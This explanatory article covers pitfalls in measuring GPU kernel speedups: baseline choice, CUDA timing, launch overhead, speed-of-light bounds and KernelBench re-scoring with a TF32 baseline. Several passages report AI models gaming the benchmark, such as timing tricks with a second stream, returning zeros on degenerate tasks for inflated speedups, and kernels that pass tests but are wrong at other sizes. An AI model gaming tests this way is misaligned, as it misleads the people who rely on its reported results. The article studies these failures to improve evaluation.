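# Baseline and timing pitfalls in measuring GPU kernel speedups

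## What a GPU kernel speedup is and how it is measured

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many small calculations at once, and it does most of the arithmetic in machine learning. Programs that use a GPU start on the computer's ordinary processor, the CPU, which sends work to the GPU. NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, part of the chip maker's guide to its CUDA programming system, defines a kernel as a function that runs on the GPU and launching a kernel as starting it. Each launch runs the same code in many parallel threads, often millions.

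A kernel normally reads its inputs from the GPU's global memory and writes its result back there. Global memory is large but slow compared with memory on the chip. The L2 cache, which the whole chip shares, is smaller and faster, and the registers, which are next to the arithmetic units, are the fastest. Much of the work in writing a fast kernel is reducing reads from and writes to global memory.

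Improvement is usually measured by the speedup, which is the running time of a reference program, the baseline, divided by the running time of the new kernel. If the baseline takes 2 milliseconds and the new kernel takes 1, the speedup is 2×. A kernel that takes 4 milliseconds against the same baseline has a speedup of 0.5×, so it is slower. *CUDA-L2* (2025), a project that uses reinforcement learning to speed up matrix multiplication, instead subtracts one from the ratio, so a kernel that halves the running time scores 1 and one that matches the baseline scores 0.

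Faster kernels make AI cheaper to train and run. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* post argues that at the scale of ChatGPT, even a 5% speedup saves a meaningful amount of energy and money. Evaluators of AI systems also treat a model's kernel speedups as a sign of how far AI research can be automated, because writing kernels is a skilled part of that research and, according to METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, one of its concrete bottlenecks.

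### Three baselines for one chain of operations

A common sequence of operations in neural networks multiplies a matrix of inputs by a matrix of weights, adds a bias (one number for each column of the result), and then applies an activation, here ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, this takes two or three lines of code. The work the GPU receives depends on how those lines run.

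By default, PyTorch runs in eager mode, which sends each operation to the GPU separately as the program reaches it. A multiplication, a bias addition and a ReLU therefore run as three kernels. The multiplication kernel writes its result to global memory, the bias kernel reads that result and writes a new one, and the ReLU kernel reads and writes once more. Each launch also adds a fixed amount of time, called launch overhead, however little work the kernel does.

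PyTorch's built-in compiler, torch.compile, analyses the chain before running it and joins operations into shared kernels, which is called fusion. PyTorch (2026) gives the example of three elementwise operations, a multiplication, an addition and a sigmoid. Fusion reduces the three kernels to one and the eight memory operations to four, because the intermediate values stay in registers.

*TorchInductor*, an early post by the compiler's developers, describes the compiler as generating nearly all kernels from scratch, except those for matrix multiplication and convolution, for which it then used PyTorch's existing kernels. The default seems to have changed little. According to jvoltci's *Inductor Fusion Heuristics*, notes on a personal site, a matrix multiplication followed by an activation still compiles to two kernels. PyTorch explains that a setting called max-autotune widens the search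 by collecting candidate multiplication kernels from several sources, including NVIDIA's own library. A candidate may include the later steps, but a fully fused one isn't guaranteed to be chosen. AMD's *Optimizing GEMM + Activation on CDNA4 with TLX* covers a harder chain, whose last step brings in a second full-size matrix, and there max-autotune mostly left that step in a separate kernel.

A vendor library is a collection of kernels that the chip maker has tuned by hand. NVIDIA has cuBLAS for matrix multiplication and cuDNN for convolution. NVIDIA's *cuBLAS* page advertises support for fusions, and NVIDIA documents a call that does the multiplication, the bias and the ReLU together, which covers the whole example chain in one kernel. But a library supports only a fixed set of fusions. In AMD's example, AMD's own library could fuse the bias but not the step with the second matrix.

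These baselines overlap because eager PyTorch also calls the vendor library. AI Radar's *PyTorch 性能剖析(第二部分)*, a repost of a Hugging Face tutorial on profiling, shows that when a programmer uses PyTorch's linear layer instead of a separate multiplication and addition, PyTorch picks a cuBLAS kernel that includes the bias addition. This leaves torch.compile nothing to fuse in that layer. The three-kernel description therefore applies only to a reference program that writes out each operation separately.

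For each case, the table below lists how many kernels run and how many times they read or write a result-sized matrix in global memory.

| How the chain runs | Kernels | Trips of a full-size result |
|---|---|---|
| Eager, three separate operations | 3 | 5 |
| Eager, linear layer followed by ReLU | 2 | 3 |
| torch.compile, default setting | 2 | 3 |
| torch.compile with max-autotune, if a fully fused candidate wins | 1 | 1 |
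| Vendor library call with bias and ReLU included | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the chain takes 2 ms in eager mode, 1.25 ms under torch.compile and 0.8 ms with the library call. A new kernel that takes 1 ms then has a speedup of 2× over eager mode, 1.25× over torch.compile or 0.8× over the library call. All three figures are correct, so readers can't interpret a reported speedup without knowing the baseline.

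### KernelBench

The common test for AI-written kernels is *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford. It has 250 tasks, each consisting of a short PyTorch program and a function that generates random inputs of a fixed size. A language model receives the program and must return a faster one with the same outputs. The model may replace some or all of the operations, using any programming language. *CUDABench* (2026), another benchmark, lists KernelBench among the most widely adopted in the field.

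The tasks come in three levels. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as one convolution or one matrix multiplication. Since eager PyTorch already runs expert-tuned kernels for many of these, a model that attempts them is often competing with the vendor's engineers. Level 2 has 100 sequences much like the chain above. A script drew one heavy operation and two to five lighter ones at random for each task, and a language model wrote the PyTorch code to match, so not every sequence is one that a practitioner would write. Level 3 has 50 complete networks, from the old image classifier AlexNet to MiniGPT, a small language model. (A further 20 tasks, built on models from the Hugging Face library, were aspirational, and the Stanford group published no scores for them.)

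A speedup counts only if the kernel's output is correct. The harness, the code that runs, checks and times the kernels, feeds five sets of random inputs to both programs and compares their outputs, with an absolute and relative tolerance of 0.01. Ouyang and colleagues at Stanford call this threshold generous, and chose it to allow for lower precision and different algorithms. They also tested 100 generated kernels on 100 sets of inputs. The 50 that passed on all five sets also passed on all 100, and the 19 that produced wrong values failed every time. The check does not cover other input sizes, so a kernel that works for only the tested shape passes. They intended this, because their aim was cheap, specialised kernels.

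The score, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which the kernel is correct and has a speedup greater than p:

fast_p = (1/N) × Σ 1(kernel i is correct and speedup i > p)

Here N is the number of tasks, and 1(…) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model attempts four tasks and produces one incorrect kernel and three correct ones, with speedups of 0.8×, 1.1× and 2.5×. Its fast_0 is 3/4, the share of kernels that are correct. Its fast_1 is 2/4 and its fast_2 is 1/4. The metric ignores how far a kernel exceeds the threshold, so correct kernels at 1.01× and 13× count equally under fast_1.

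The first results were poor. On an NVIDIA L40S GPU, with one attempt per task and eager PyTorch as the baseline, DeepSeek R1 reached a fast_1 of 12% on Level 1, 36% on Level 2 and 2% on Level 3. That is 49 of 250 tasks, or just under 20%. No other model did better overall, and OpenAI's o1 reached 40 tasks. The often-repeated finding that models matched PyTorch on fewer than one task in five comes from these results. It describes early-2025 models working without feedback, and it understates what even those models could do. When Ouyang and colleagues gave R1 ten rounds with compiler errors, test results and timing profiles, and kept the best kernel from each task, the count rose to 124 of 250. METR soon got better results from the same generation of models with a more elaborate agent.

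### A timing run, step by step

Timing is a small part of a benchmark run. In a representative workload from *KREX* (2026), a system for sharing GPUs between such runs, one benchmarking command takes 2.6 seconds. Start-up and compilation take up 81% of that time, and the correctness check takes up 10%. The timed loop, which provides the entire speed measurement, lasts 0.22 seconds.

When the CPU launches a kernel, it places the job in a queue and moves on without waiting for the GPU. The launch returns immediately, as NVIDIA's *Asynchronous Execution* explains, usually before the GPU has finished the work and sometimes before it has started. Reading the CPU's clock before and after the call therefore does not measure how long the kernel takes. PyTorch's *CUDA semantics* page warns that timings without synchronisation are inaccurate for this reason.

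This error can easily look like a real speedup, because the naive timer measures only the launch calls, and their total time depends on how many kernels are launched. If each call returns after 0.01 milliseconds, the timer reads 0.03 milliseconds for the three-kernel eager chain and 0.01 milliseconds for a single fused kernel. That gives a speedup of 3× even if the fused kernel takes longer than the chain on the GPU.

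One fix is to make the CPU wait for the GPU before reading the clock. PyTorch's synchronise command does this by blocking the program until the GPU has emptied its queue, so the measured time includes the actual work. Atkins and MacLeod point out in *How to Accurately Time CUDA Kernels in Pytorch* that it also includes some of the launch overhead, which matters more for shorter kernels.

Most harnesses therefore time kernels on the GPU, using CUDA events. A CUDA event is a marker that the CPU puts into the same queue as the kernels. The GPU works through this queue, which NVIDIA calls a stream, in order and records a timestamp when it reaches a marker. The harness queues a start event, the kernel and an end event, synchronises once so that all three are complete, and then gets the difference between the two timestamps, which PyTorch's *Event* class returns in milliseconds.

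Timing with events can go wrong in two ways. If a kernel is very short, the GPU can record the start event before the CPU has launched the kernel, so the measurement includes time the GPU spends idle. Atkins and MacLeod recommend queueing some filler work first, so that the events and the kernel are already in the queue when the GPU reaches them. Events also track only their own stream, so if a generated program computes on a second stream, the end event may be recorded before the work finishes. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the benchmark, lists this use of a second stream among the ways models have obtained falsely short times.

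The harness first does a few warm-up runs and discards their timings, because the first calls to a kernel can include setup work that later calls do not. PyTorch may still be generating code or trying several convolution kernels to find the best one for the input size. CUDA may load a kernel only when a program first needs it, and PyTorch has to request memory that it will reuse later. A measurement of the kernel's speed in steady use has to exclude this work.

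The harness then repeats the measurement because single readings vary. Ouyang and colleagues used three warm-up runs and 100 timed runs for each program, and calculated the speedup by dividing the baseline's mean time by the new kernel's. The standard deviation stayed below 3% of the mean. That variation is small compared with a 2× speedup but not with a 1.02× speedup, which would count as a success under fast_1.

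When a kernel is timed repeatedly, data left in the L2 cache by one run can make the next run faster than it would be from a fresh start. Many harnesses therefore flush the cache between runs by writing a block of zeros large enough to push the old contents out (40 megabytes on an NVIDIA A100). The GPU's clock speed also drifts with temperature and power draw. An operator can request a fixed clock speed, but the chip may still slow down if it gets too hot or draws too much power.

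There is no single agreed way to measure a kernel speedup. The table compares KernelBench's original procedure with four others: *CUDA-L2*; *CUDABeaver* (2026), a benchmark for repairing broken GPU code; *Xe-Forge* (2026), a system that writes kernels for Intel's GPUs; and *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), a study of coding agents.

| Source | Warm-up | Timed runs | Other steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | 3 runs | 100 | ratio of means |
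| *CUDABeaver*, on KernelBench tasks | 3 runs | 100 | cache flush before each run; ratio of means; 10 separate launches of the whole program |
| *Xe-Forge* | 200 runs | 100 | 256 MB cache flush and a filler multiplication before each run |
| *Ask, Don't Equip* | 20 runs | 3 × 40 | 32 MB cache flush; median; clock speed left free |
| *CUDA-L2* | 10 seconds | at least 30 seconds | random order of the two kernels; mean of the single-run scores |

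All of these are defensible, and some of the differences depend on what the kernel is for. *CUDA-L2* times its kernels both back to back and with pauses in between, because a batch job keeps the cache warm, while a server's cache may go cold between requests.

### Choices that can move the ratio

Inspect Evals' *KernelBench*, the version of the test in the UK government's evaluation library, turns many of these decisions into settings. The user picks the number format, the number of timed trials, the threshold p and one of four timing methods. Other choices come with the machine, or with the way somebody writes up the results. In rough order from the task to the headline, the ones that can change a speedup while the kernel's code stays the same are:

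- the baseline: eager PyTorch, torch.compile in one of its modes, or a vendor library, and how the reference program spells out its operations
- the precision that the baseline may use, above all whether its 32-bit matrix arithmetic may run in TF32, a reduced-precision mode for the GPU's fast matrix units (the tensor cores), which PyTorch by default leaves off for matrix multiplications and on for convolutions
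- the size of the inputs, which decides how much launch overhead weighs and how close a kernel can come to its speed-of-light bound, the shortest time that the hardware's peak arithmetic rate and memory bandwidth allow
- the timing procedure: CPU clock or events, the amount of warm-up, the state of the cache, mean or median
- the GPU model, its clock speed, and the versions of PyTorch, CUDA and the libraries
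- the number of attempts, since many studies score best-of-k, the fastest correct kernel among k tries
- the way of combining tasks, whether as fast_p or as a geometric mean (the n-th root of the product of n speedups), and what a failed task contributes to it

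## What arithmetic shows about launch overhead, input size and physical limits

Launch overhead stays about the same as inputs grow, while the work on the GPU increases. The speedup of one program over another can therefore be quite different on small and large inputs. Simple arithmetic predicts whether the speedup rises or falls as inputs grow. A similar calculation gives a minimum running time, which rules out some claimed speedups as physically impossible.

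### Launch overhead plus work

In the simplest model, each kernel's measured time is its launch overhead plus its work on the GPU. If every launch costs o, the baseline needs b of work and the new kernel needs k, then

speedup = (o + b) / (o + k)

Overhead shared by both timings pulls the measured speedup towards 1, so it makes both speedups and slowdowns look smaller. If the overhead is 5 microseconds (µs) and the baseline has 4 µs of work, a new kernel with 2 µs of work does the work twice as fast, but its measured speedup is only 9/7, or 1.29×. With 8 µs of work, the new kernel would have a measured speedup of 9/13, or 0.69×, compared with 0.5× for the work alone.

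Fusion has the opposite effect, because the two programs no longer have the same number of launches. For n separate operations, each with work b, against one fused kernel,

speedup = n(o + b) / (o + k)

Suppose each launch adds 5 µs, four separate operations need 2 µs of work each, and a fused kernel needs 6 µs of work. Fusion cuts the total time from 28 µs to 11 µs, a speedup of about 2.5×, although the GPU's work falls only from 8 µs to 6 µs, or 1.33×. Avoiding three launches accounts for 15 of the 17 µs saved. On inputs so small that launch overhead dominates, the speedup approaches the number of operations fused, so fusing four gives nearly 4× even if the fused kernel is inefficient.

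The table repeats these cases with a thousand times as much work and adds a fused kernel that is slower than the operations it replaces. All times are invented for illustration.

| Case | Baseline (µs) | New kernel (µs) | Measured speedup | Work alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation, small input | 5 + 4 | 5 + 2 | 1.29× | 2× |
| One operation, large input | 5 + 4,000 | 5 + 2,000 | 2.00× | 2× |
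| Four operations fused, small input | 4 × (5 + 2) | 5 + 6 | 2.5× | 1.33× |
| Four operations fused, large input | 4 × (5 + 2,000) | 5 + 6,000 | 1.34× | 1.33× |
| Four operations fused badly, small input | 4 × (5 + 2) | 5 + 10 | 1.87× | 0.8× |
| Four operations fused badly, large input | 4 × (5 + 2,000) | 5 + 10,000 | 0.80× | 0.8× |

The badly fused kernel matters most for a score like fast_1, which counts wins. Excluding launch overhead, it takes 25% longer than the separate operations, yet it wins easily on the small input. This can't happen when a single operation is compared with another single operation, because equal overhead on both sides shrinks a speedup or slowdown but can't reverse it.

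An overhead of 5 µs is fairly low for a PyTorch program. NVIDIA's documentation lists 10 to 100 µs for the step from Python into compiled code, 5 to 20 µs for the library's bookkeeping (such as choosing a kernel), 5 to 15 µs for the driver and 1 to 5 µs for handing the work to the GPU.

But the CPU can prepare the next launch while the GPU is still busy, so these overheads don't all add to the running time. NVIDIA's *Getting Started with CUDA Graphs* measures this on a V100, an older GPU, with a kernel that runs for 2.9 µs. Including overhead, each kernel takes 9.6 µs when the program waits for the GPU after every launch, and 3.8 µs when it waits only after every 20 launches. With a CUDA graph, which records a sequence of launches so that the CPU can start them all with one call, each kernel takes 3.4 µs. The overhead per kernel is therefore 6.7, 0.9 or 0.5 µs, depending on how the program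 launches it.

The additive model fits a program that waits for each kernel to finish before launching the next. If the CPU launches kernels without waiting, the slower of launching and execution limits the speed. In the example of four small operations, the CPU takes 20 µs to launch them all and the last kernel finishes 2 µs later, so the baseline takes 22 µs instead of 28 µs and the speedup drops from 2.5× to 2×.

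*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured launch overhead in a language model generating text for a single user. Each launch takes the CPU about 30 µs, while each kernel runs for about 10 µs on an H100 and about 200 µs on the slower L4. Switching to CUDA graphs cut the time per step from 14.83 to 11.78 milliseconds on the H100 (1.26×), and from 64.48 to 62.50 on the L4 (1.03×). Adding the launch and kernel times would have predicted a gain of up to 4× on the H100, so most of the launch time there was probably already overlapping with GPU work. Overhead still matters more when kernels are short, as the arithmetic predicts, whether because the input is small or because the GPU is fast. *Chopper* (2025), which profiles the training of language models, likewise found that the effect of launch overhead shrinks as batches and text sequences grow.

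It's debatable whether a benchmark should count launch overhead. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) leaves it out by timing kernels with an NVIDIA profiler that reports only execution on the GPU, so that a speedup reflects only better computing. The well-fused kernel above has a 1.33× speedup at either size by that method. Excluding launch overhead makes sense if the kernel will end up inside a CUDA graph. If it will run on small inputs in an ordinary eager program, the avoided launches save the user time, and leaving them out understates the benefit.

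### KernelBench's larger inputs

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab found that dozens of Level 1 and Level 2 tasks in the original KernelBench finished within microseconds on an H100, so short a time that launch overhead can dominate the measurement. For version 0.1, the lab enlarged the inputs at both levels and shrank the tasks that ran longer than 15 milliseconds, aiming for 1 to 15 milliseconds per task on that GPU.

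The last column below gives the overhead model's estimate of the measured speedup for a kernel that halves the GPU's work, assuming each of the lab's old times included 5 µs of overhead. At the new sizes, the same kernel would show a speedup of 2.00× on all four tasks.

| Task | Old time (ms) | New time (ms) | Old score of a kernel that halves the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square matrix multiplication | 0.347 | 3.81 | 1.97× |
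| Batched matrix multiplication | 0.104 | 8.47 | 1.91× |
| Sum reduction | 0.0148 | 5.41 | 1.49× |
| ReLU | 0.013 | 6.97 | 1.44× |

So the change matters a lot for ReLU and hardly at all for the square multiplication, which already ran long enough. To score 2× on the old ReLU task, a kernel had to cut 8 µs of work to 1.5 µs, more than a fivefold improvement.

No single factor therefore converts scores from the old version to the new one. On single operations, larger inputs make high thresholds such as fast_2 easier to reach for a kernel that really is twice as fast. On Level 2, where most gains come from fusion, larger inputs remove the extra speedup from avoiding launches, so a model's fast_1 could fall even though its kernels are no worse. The lab also repaired flawed tasks in the same revision, and larger inputs are less likely to stay in the L2 cache between runs.

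A fair comparison requires running both models' kernels on the same version. Kernels written for the old input sizes may fail on the new ones, and the model would then have to rewrite them.

Larger inputs aren't always more realistic, because some real workloads, such as the single-user text generation above, consist of very short kernels. KernelBench's new sizes give a cleaner measure of how well a kernel uses the GPU, but they are less informative about its value to a program that spends its time on small inputs. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) shares the Stanford lab's concern that trivial sizes mask differences in performance, but it used a language model to propose realistic dimensions for each training problem.

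### The speed-of-light bound

The overhead model deals with time added to the GPU's work, and the speed-of-light bound with the work itself. A kernel has to carry out the arithmetic and move its inputs and outputs to and from global memory. The GPU can do both at once, so at best the total equals the longer of the two:

minimum time = max(operations / peak arithmetic rate, bytes moved / peak memory bandwidth)

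The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab works this out for multiplying two 4096×4096 BF16 matrices on an H100. BF16 uses two bytes per number.

- **Arithmetic:** each of the 4096² entries in the result needs 4096 multiplications and about as many additions. That makes 2 × 4096³, or about 137 billion operations. At the H100's peak of about 990 trillion per second, they take 0.138 milliseconds.
- **Memory:** the kernel must read two matrices and write one, which is 3 × 4096² × 2 bytes, or about 101 million bytes. At 3.35 trillion bytes per second, this takes 0.03 milliseconds.

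The bound is the larger figure, 0.138 milliseconds. Arithmetic is the limit here because a large matrix multiplication uses each number many times. For square BF16 matrices of size N, the same formulas give N/3 operations per byte. The H100 can do about 296 operations in the time it takes to move one byte, so memory is the limit when N is below roughly 890. An operation like ReLU does so little with each number that memory is the limit at any size.

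If a kernel is reported to take 0.1 milliseconds for the 4096×4096 multiplication, either the timing is wrong or the kernel isn't doing the full computation in BF16. The bound also caps the speedup. If the baseline takes 0.2 milliseconds, no kernel that does all the work can achieve a speedup above 0.2/0.138, or 1.45×. Hari and colleagues calculated such caps for 59 KernelBench tasks on an H100, and the caps had a geometric mean of 7.46× over PyTorch. The best kernels from all their experiments reached 3.91×.

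The cap's accuracy depends on its assumptions, most of all the assumed numerical precision. KernelBench supplies 32-bit inputs, but Hari and colleagues let kernels calculate in 16-bit formats, which the hardware handles faster. A bound based on 32-bit rates could have flagged legitimate kernels, so they checked for cheating with the 16-bit rate and flagged a time only if it was more than 10% below the bound.

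The true minimum runtime is longer than the simple formula suggests because on-chip memory is finite, so a kernel may have to read the same data twice. *SOLAR* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that derives bounds from PyTorch code. On KernelBench's Level 1, eager PyTorch takes 4.3 times as long as the bound if the bound assumes unlimited on-chip memory, but 1.9 times as long if it uses the real size. On Level 2, the gap is 21.6× if the bound assumes every possible fusion succeeds and 5.1× if it assumes no fusion. A better kernel can't necessarily close a large gap to the bound.

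The formula doesn't include launch overhead either. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a pair of small matrix multiplications has a bound of 0.82 µs when fused. If the timer counts launches, the 5 µs of overhead assumed earlier would bring the measured time of a kernel that reached this bound to about 5.8 µs, or about seven times the bound.

A runtime below the bound is grounds for rejecting a result, but a runtime above it doesn't prove the result is valid. Hari and colleagues found that most kernels that gamed the test were too slow to break the bound. With one of their setups, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a geometric mean speedup of 5.34× before they removed invalid kernels and 2.85× after, both under the 7.46× cap.

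*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a stricter version of KernelBench, describes an incorrect kernel written by the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 to compute a loss from a large table of predictions and a list of targets. The kernel matched the targets to the table's rows instead of its columns. It passed the correctness tests because random data gives nearly the same average either way, and it scored an 8.3× speedup. A bound based on the amount of work would not catch the error, because the kernel still read the whole table and did about the right amount of arithmetic.

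A result below the bound also doesn't prove that somebody cheated. Huang and colleagues' tool uses the sizes of the inputs but not their values, so it misses mathematical shortcuts. For example, one KernelBench task subtracts from each number the average of that number alone, which always gives zero. A kernel that skips the preceding matrix multiplication and writes zeros is correct for any ordinary input and far faster than the bound. In *SOL-ExecBench*, an NVIDIA benchmark built around these bounds, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) treat a result below the bound as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the calculation, which seems right.

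Lin and colleagues also use the bound for scoring. Across their workloads, a kernel's speedup over PyTorch had almost no correlation with its distance from the bound (r = 0.10 on logarithmic scales). A kernel can be ten times as fast as the PyTorch reference and still take more than ten times the minimum. Their score is

score = (baseline − bound) / ((kernel − bound) + (baseline − bound))

where each term is a time. Matching the baseline gives 0.5 and reaching the bound gives 1. Suppose the baseline takes 100 µs and the new kernel 60 µs, a speedup of 1.67×. The score is 0.83 if the bound is 50 µs but 0.63 if it is 5 µs, because in that case much more room remains. The score still contains a baseline, though. Lin and colleagues keep theirs unpublished and may replace it with a faster one, which would lower the score of an unchanged kernel.

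### One input size or many

A model can tune its kernel to the fixed input size of a KernelBench task, and Zhang and colleagues defend this as ordinary practice. In their example, a Level 2 task with 64 channels, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a loop that always runs 64 times, so the compiler can write out all the steps in advance and keep the intermediate values in registers. The kernel was 2.2× as fast as PyTorch. They argue that the compiler would lose much of that advantage if the number of channels varied. In their view, such specialisation is the main reason hand-written kernels beat general libraries, and testing other sizes would measure robustness instead of skill at optimisation.

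A kernel that accepts any input size can be only slightly slower than one compiled for a specific size, at least for simple operations. *Deep Learning Compilers* (2026) compared the two on a chain of elementwise operations at four sizes, and the general kernel ran 3.2% to 10.8% slower. Compiling a separate kernel for each size took 2.5 seconds in total, against about 0.8 seconds for the general one. The slowdown may well be larger for a chain that depends on keeping 64 channels in registers.

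A speedup at one input size may not hold at another. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models improve kernels over many rounds at one size, then timed the results at sizes not used in the search. Kernels for layer normalisation, which rescales each row of data, and for a linear layer with ReLU lost speed relative to PyTorch, while a kernel for a block of ResNet, an image network, kept its advantage.

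*Tile-Level Activation Overlap for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) reports a wide range of speedups for two hand-designed fused kernels, timed on four language models at five batch sizes. The best speedup over eager PyTorch was 2.47×, on a model with half a billion parameters and a batch size of 256. On a model with 72 billion parameters and a batch size of 4,096, both kernels ran at about the same speed as PyTorch (0.99×). One kernel was faster in 13 of the 20 cases and the other in 7, mostly large models with large batches, so a test at a single size could have shown either to be faster.

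Speedup varies much more with input size when the reference program is poor. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports a kernel speedup of about 8,700× on an input with a total sequence length of 983 and about 21,400× at a length of 2,857. The kernel takes about 1.5 times as long on the longer input, while the PyTorch reference takes 3.6 times as long.

Other kernels keep most of their speedup on inputs they were not tuned for. *ForgeStencil* (2026) covers stencils, which update each point of a grid from its neighbours. The geometric mean speedup was 4.11× on the cube-shaped grids used for tuning and 4.04× on long or thin grids that the tuning had not targeted. But one kernel's speedup fell from 3.42× to 2.70×, so how far tuning carries over has to be measured for each kernel.

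A more serious risk is that a kernel gives wrong answers at other sizes. Zhang and colleagues had two language models review the fast kernels that survived their tests. Both flagged the 64-channel kernel as a cheat, along with another by GPT-5.5 that always adds up 128 terms. Zhang and colleagues overruled the models because both kernels are correct for the stated task. But the reference program for the 128-term kernel has a default size of 512, and at that size the kernel would leave out three quarters of each sum and return wrong numbers without an error message.

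Programmers can avoid this by adding a check that sends unfamiliar sizes to a general kernel. *CAKE* (2026), a system in which AI agents and a compiler develop kernels together, tunes kernels for individual sizes and groups them into collections. Each collection has a dispatcher that picks a kernel for the input, with a fallback for sizes the tuned kernels don't cover. Three such collections had geometric mean speedups of 1.42× over 112 input sizes, 2.12× over 198 and 1.80× over 124.

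It is also unclear how much models specialise kernels for an input size when they have the chance. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) asked models for kernels at ten input sizes and recorded their tile sizes, the sizes of the blocks into which a kernel divides its work. For matrix multiplication, three values accounted for up to 78% of the kernels, whatever input size the prompt specified. The kernels worked about equally often at every input size, so a correctness test would not reveal this habit, but timing them at several sizes could.

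Lin and colleagues' benchmark sensibly fixes the dimensions that belong to a model's architecture and varies those that change in use, typically the batch size (1 to 64) and the sequence length (128 to 8,192). Most problems have 16 combinations of these values. A kernel can therefore rely on a fixed number of channels, as it could in a deployed model, but its score doesn't come from a single favorable input size.

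## Re-scoring the same kernels against a baseline that uses tensor cores

PyTorch can multiply 32-bit matrices several times faster if the user changes one setting, which KernelBench's original baseline did not use. For KernelBench-Verified, Zhang and colleagues at Meta and Stanford turned the setting on, tightened the correctness tests, and scored a set of AI-written kernels again. The average speedup of the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, meaning its unchanged kernels were now slower than PyTorch on average.

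Most of the drop in speedup comes from changing the baseline. It's less clear that 0.88× is the fairer figure, because some of the kernels probably couldn't use the faster tensor-core arithmetic when Zhang and colleagues timed them.

### TF32 and PyTorch's defaults

An ordinary 32-bit number (FP32) has one sign bit, 8 exponent bits, which set the range of sizes it can represent, and 23 mantissa bits, which hold its digits. TF32 keeps the sign and exponent but only 10 bits of mantissa, according to MONAI's *Precision and Accelerating*, a guide for users of a medical imaging library. TF32 therefore has 19 bits in total, not the "19-bit mantissa" that Zhang and colleagues mistakenly describe. It covers the same range as FP32 but has about three reliable decimal digits instead of seven.

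The matrices stay in memory as 32-bit numbers, but in TF32 mode the tensor cores read only the first 10 mantissa bits of each input, which lets them run much faster. For the H200, the GPU in this experiment, NVIDIA lists peak rates of 67 trillion operations per second in ordinary FP32 and 989 trillion in TF32. The TF32 figure assumes matrices with a regular pattern of zeros that the chip can skip. Without that pattern, the peak is half as high, about 495 trillion, or 7.4 times the FP32 rate.

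The command is `torch.set_float32_matmul_precision('high')`. The default value, "highest", keeps full FP32. According to PyTorch's *torch.set_float32_matmul_precision* page, the command does not affect convolutions. They have a separate TF32 switch, which is on by default. In their caption for the command, Zhang and colleagues describe it as covering convolutions too, but the convolutions in the old baseline were already using tensor cores unless something else had turned TF32 off for them.

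PyTorch added TF32 in version 1.7 and at first used it by default for both kinds of operation. Its developers found the loss of accuracy negligible for many programs but significant for some, and since version 1.12 users have had to turn TF32 on themselves for matrix multiplications. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026) recommends doing so for any network that doesn't need full precision. It also warns of surprising results, such as slight changes to a matrix when it is multiplied by the identity matrix in TF32.

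Ouyang and colleagues used PyTorch 2.5.0 for the original KernelBench results, so their baseline multiplied matrices in full FP32 unless they changed the default. NVIDIA's PyTorch containers turn on TF32 for matrix multiplications, according to MONAI, so two groups can both use the default settings they were given and still have different baselines.

### How Zhang and colleagues re-scored the kernels

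The May 2026 test covered seven models: GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Each model received the standard KernelBench prompt with the PyTorch program to replace, and got no feedback on its answers. It had five attempts at each task, and only the fastest correct kernel counted. The baseline ran in eager mode, which is discussed in a later section. A model's score is its geometric mean speedup over the tasks it solved, so unsolved tasks don't lower it.

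Zhang and colleagues excluded three Level 2 tasks whose output is zero whatever the input. GPT-5.5 had exploited this in all three by returning zeros, for speedups of 71×, 34× and 235×. Including those results would raise its final Level 2 score from 0.85× to about 0.98×.

To separate the effects of the two changes, they scored the models under four conditions, combining the FP32 or TF32 baseline with the original or stricter tests. The stricter tests, which the models didn't see, run each kernel on the usual inputs and on those inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. KernelBench's usual inputs are mostly random numbers between 0 and 1, so a kernel that mishandles negative numbers can pass. For example, GPT-5.5's kernel for ReLU returned its input unchanged.

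Some failures came from poor numerics rather than shortcuts. In a chain of operations ending in group normalisation, GPT-5.5 calculated a variance by subtracting two nearly equal numbers. The result was accurate enough on the usual inputs, but tripling those inputs produced errors of up to 0.236. A kernel that fails on any of the four input sets counts as wrong. Timing always uses the original inputs.

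### What each change did to the scores

The table gives GPT-5.5's average speedup before and after both changes, and the number of tasks each change affected. The original Level 3 score is an estimate from the other three.

| Level | Original score | Final score | Baseline only | Tests only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (single operations) | 1.37× | 0.90× | 16 | 26 | 0 | 58 |
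| 2 (sequences) | 1.67× | 0.85× | 32 | 2 | 5 | 61 |
| 3 (whole networks) | about 1.15× | 0.92× | 5 | 1 | 1 | 43 |
| All | 1.43× | 0.88× | 53 (21.2%) | 29 (11.6%) | 6 (2.4%) | 162 (64.8%) |

At Level 2, the new baseline alone lowered the score from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the stricter tests then lowered it to 0.85×. The tests had a larger effect at Level 1, where they lowered the score from 1.37× to 1.17×, and the new baseline then lowered it to 0.90×.

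A task counts as affected by the baseline if at least one model's speedup on it fell by half or more, which means PyTorch became at least twice as fast. The last column may therefore include tasks where PyTorch sped up by less than a factor of two. A task counts as affected by the tests if at least one model had a kernel that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones.

If a kernel's own time stays the same, the fall in its speedup doesn't depend on the kernel at all:

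(FP32 baseline / kernel) ÷ (TF32 baseline / kernel) = FP32 baseline / TF32 baseline

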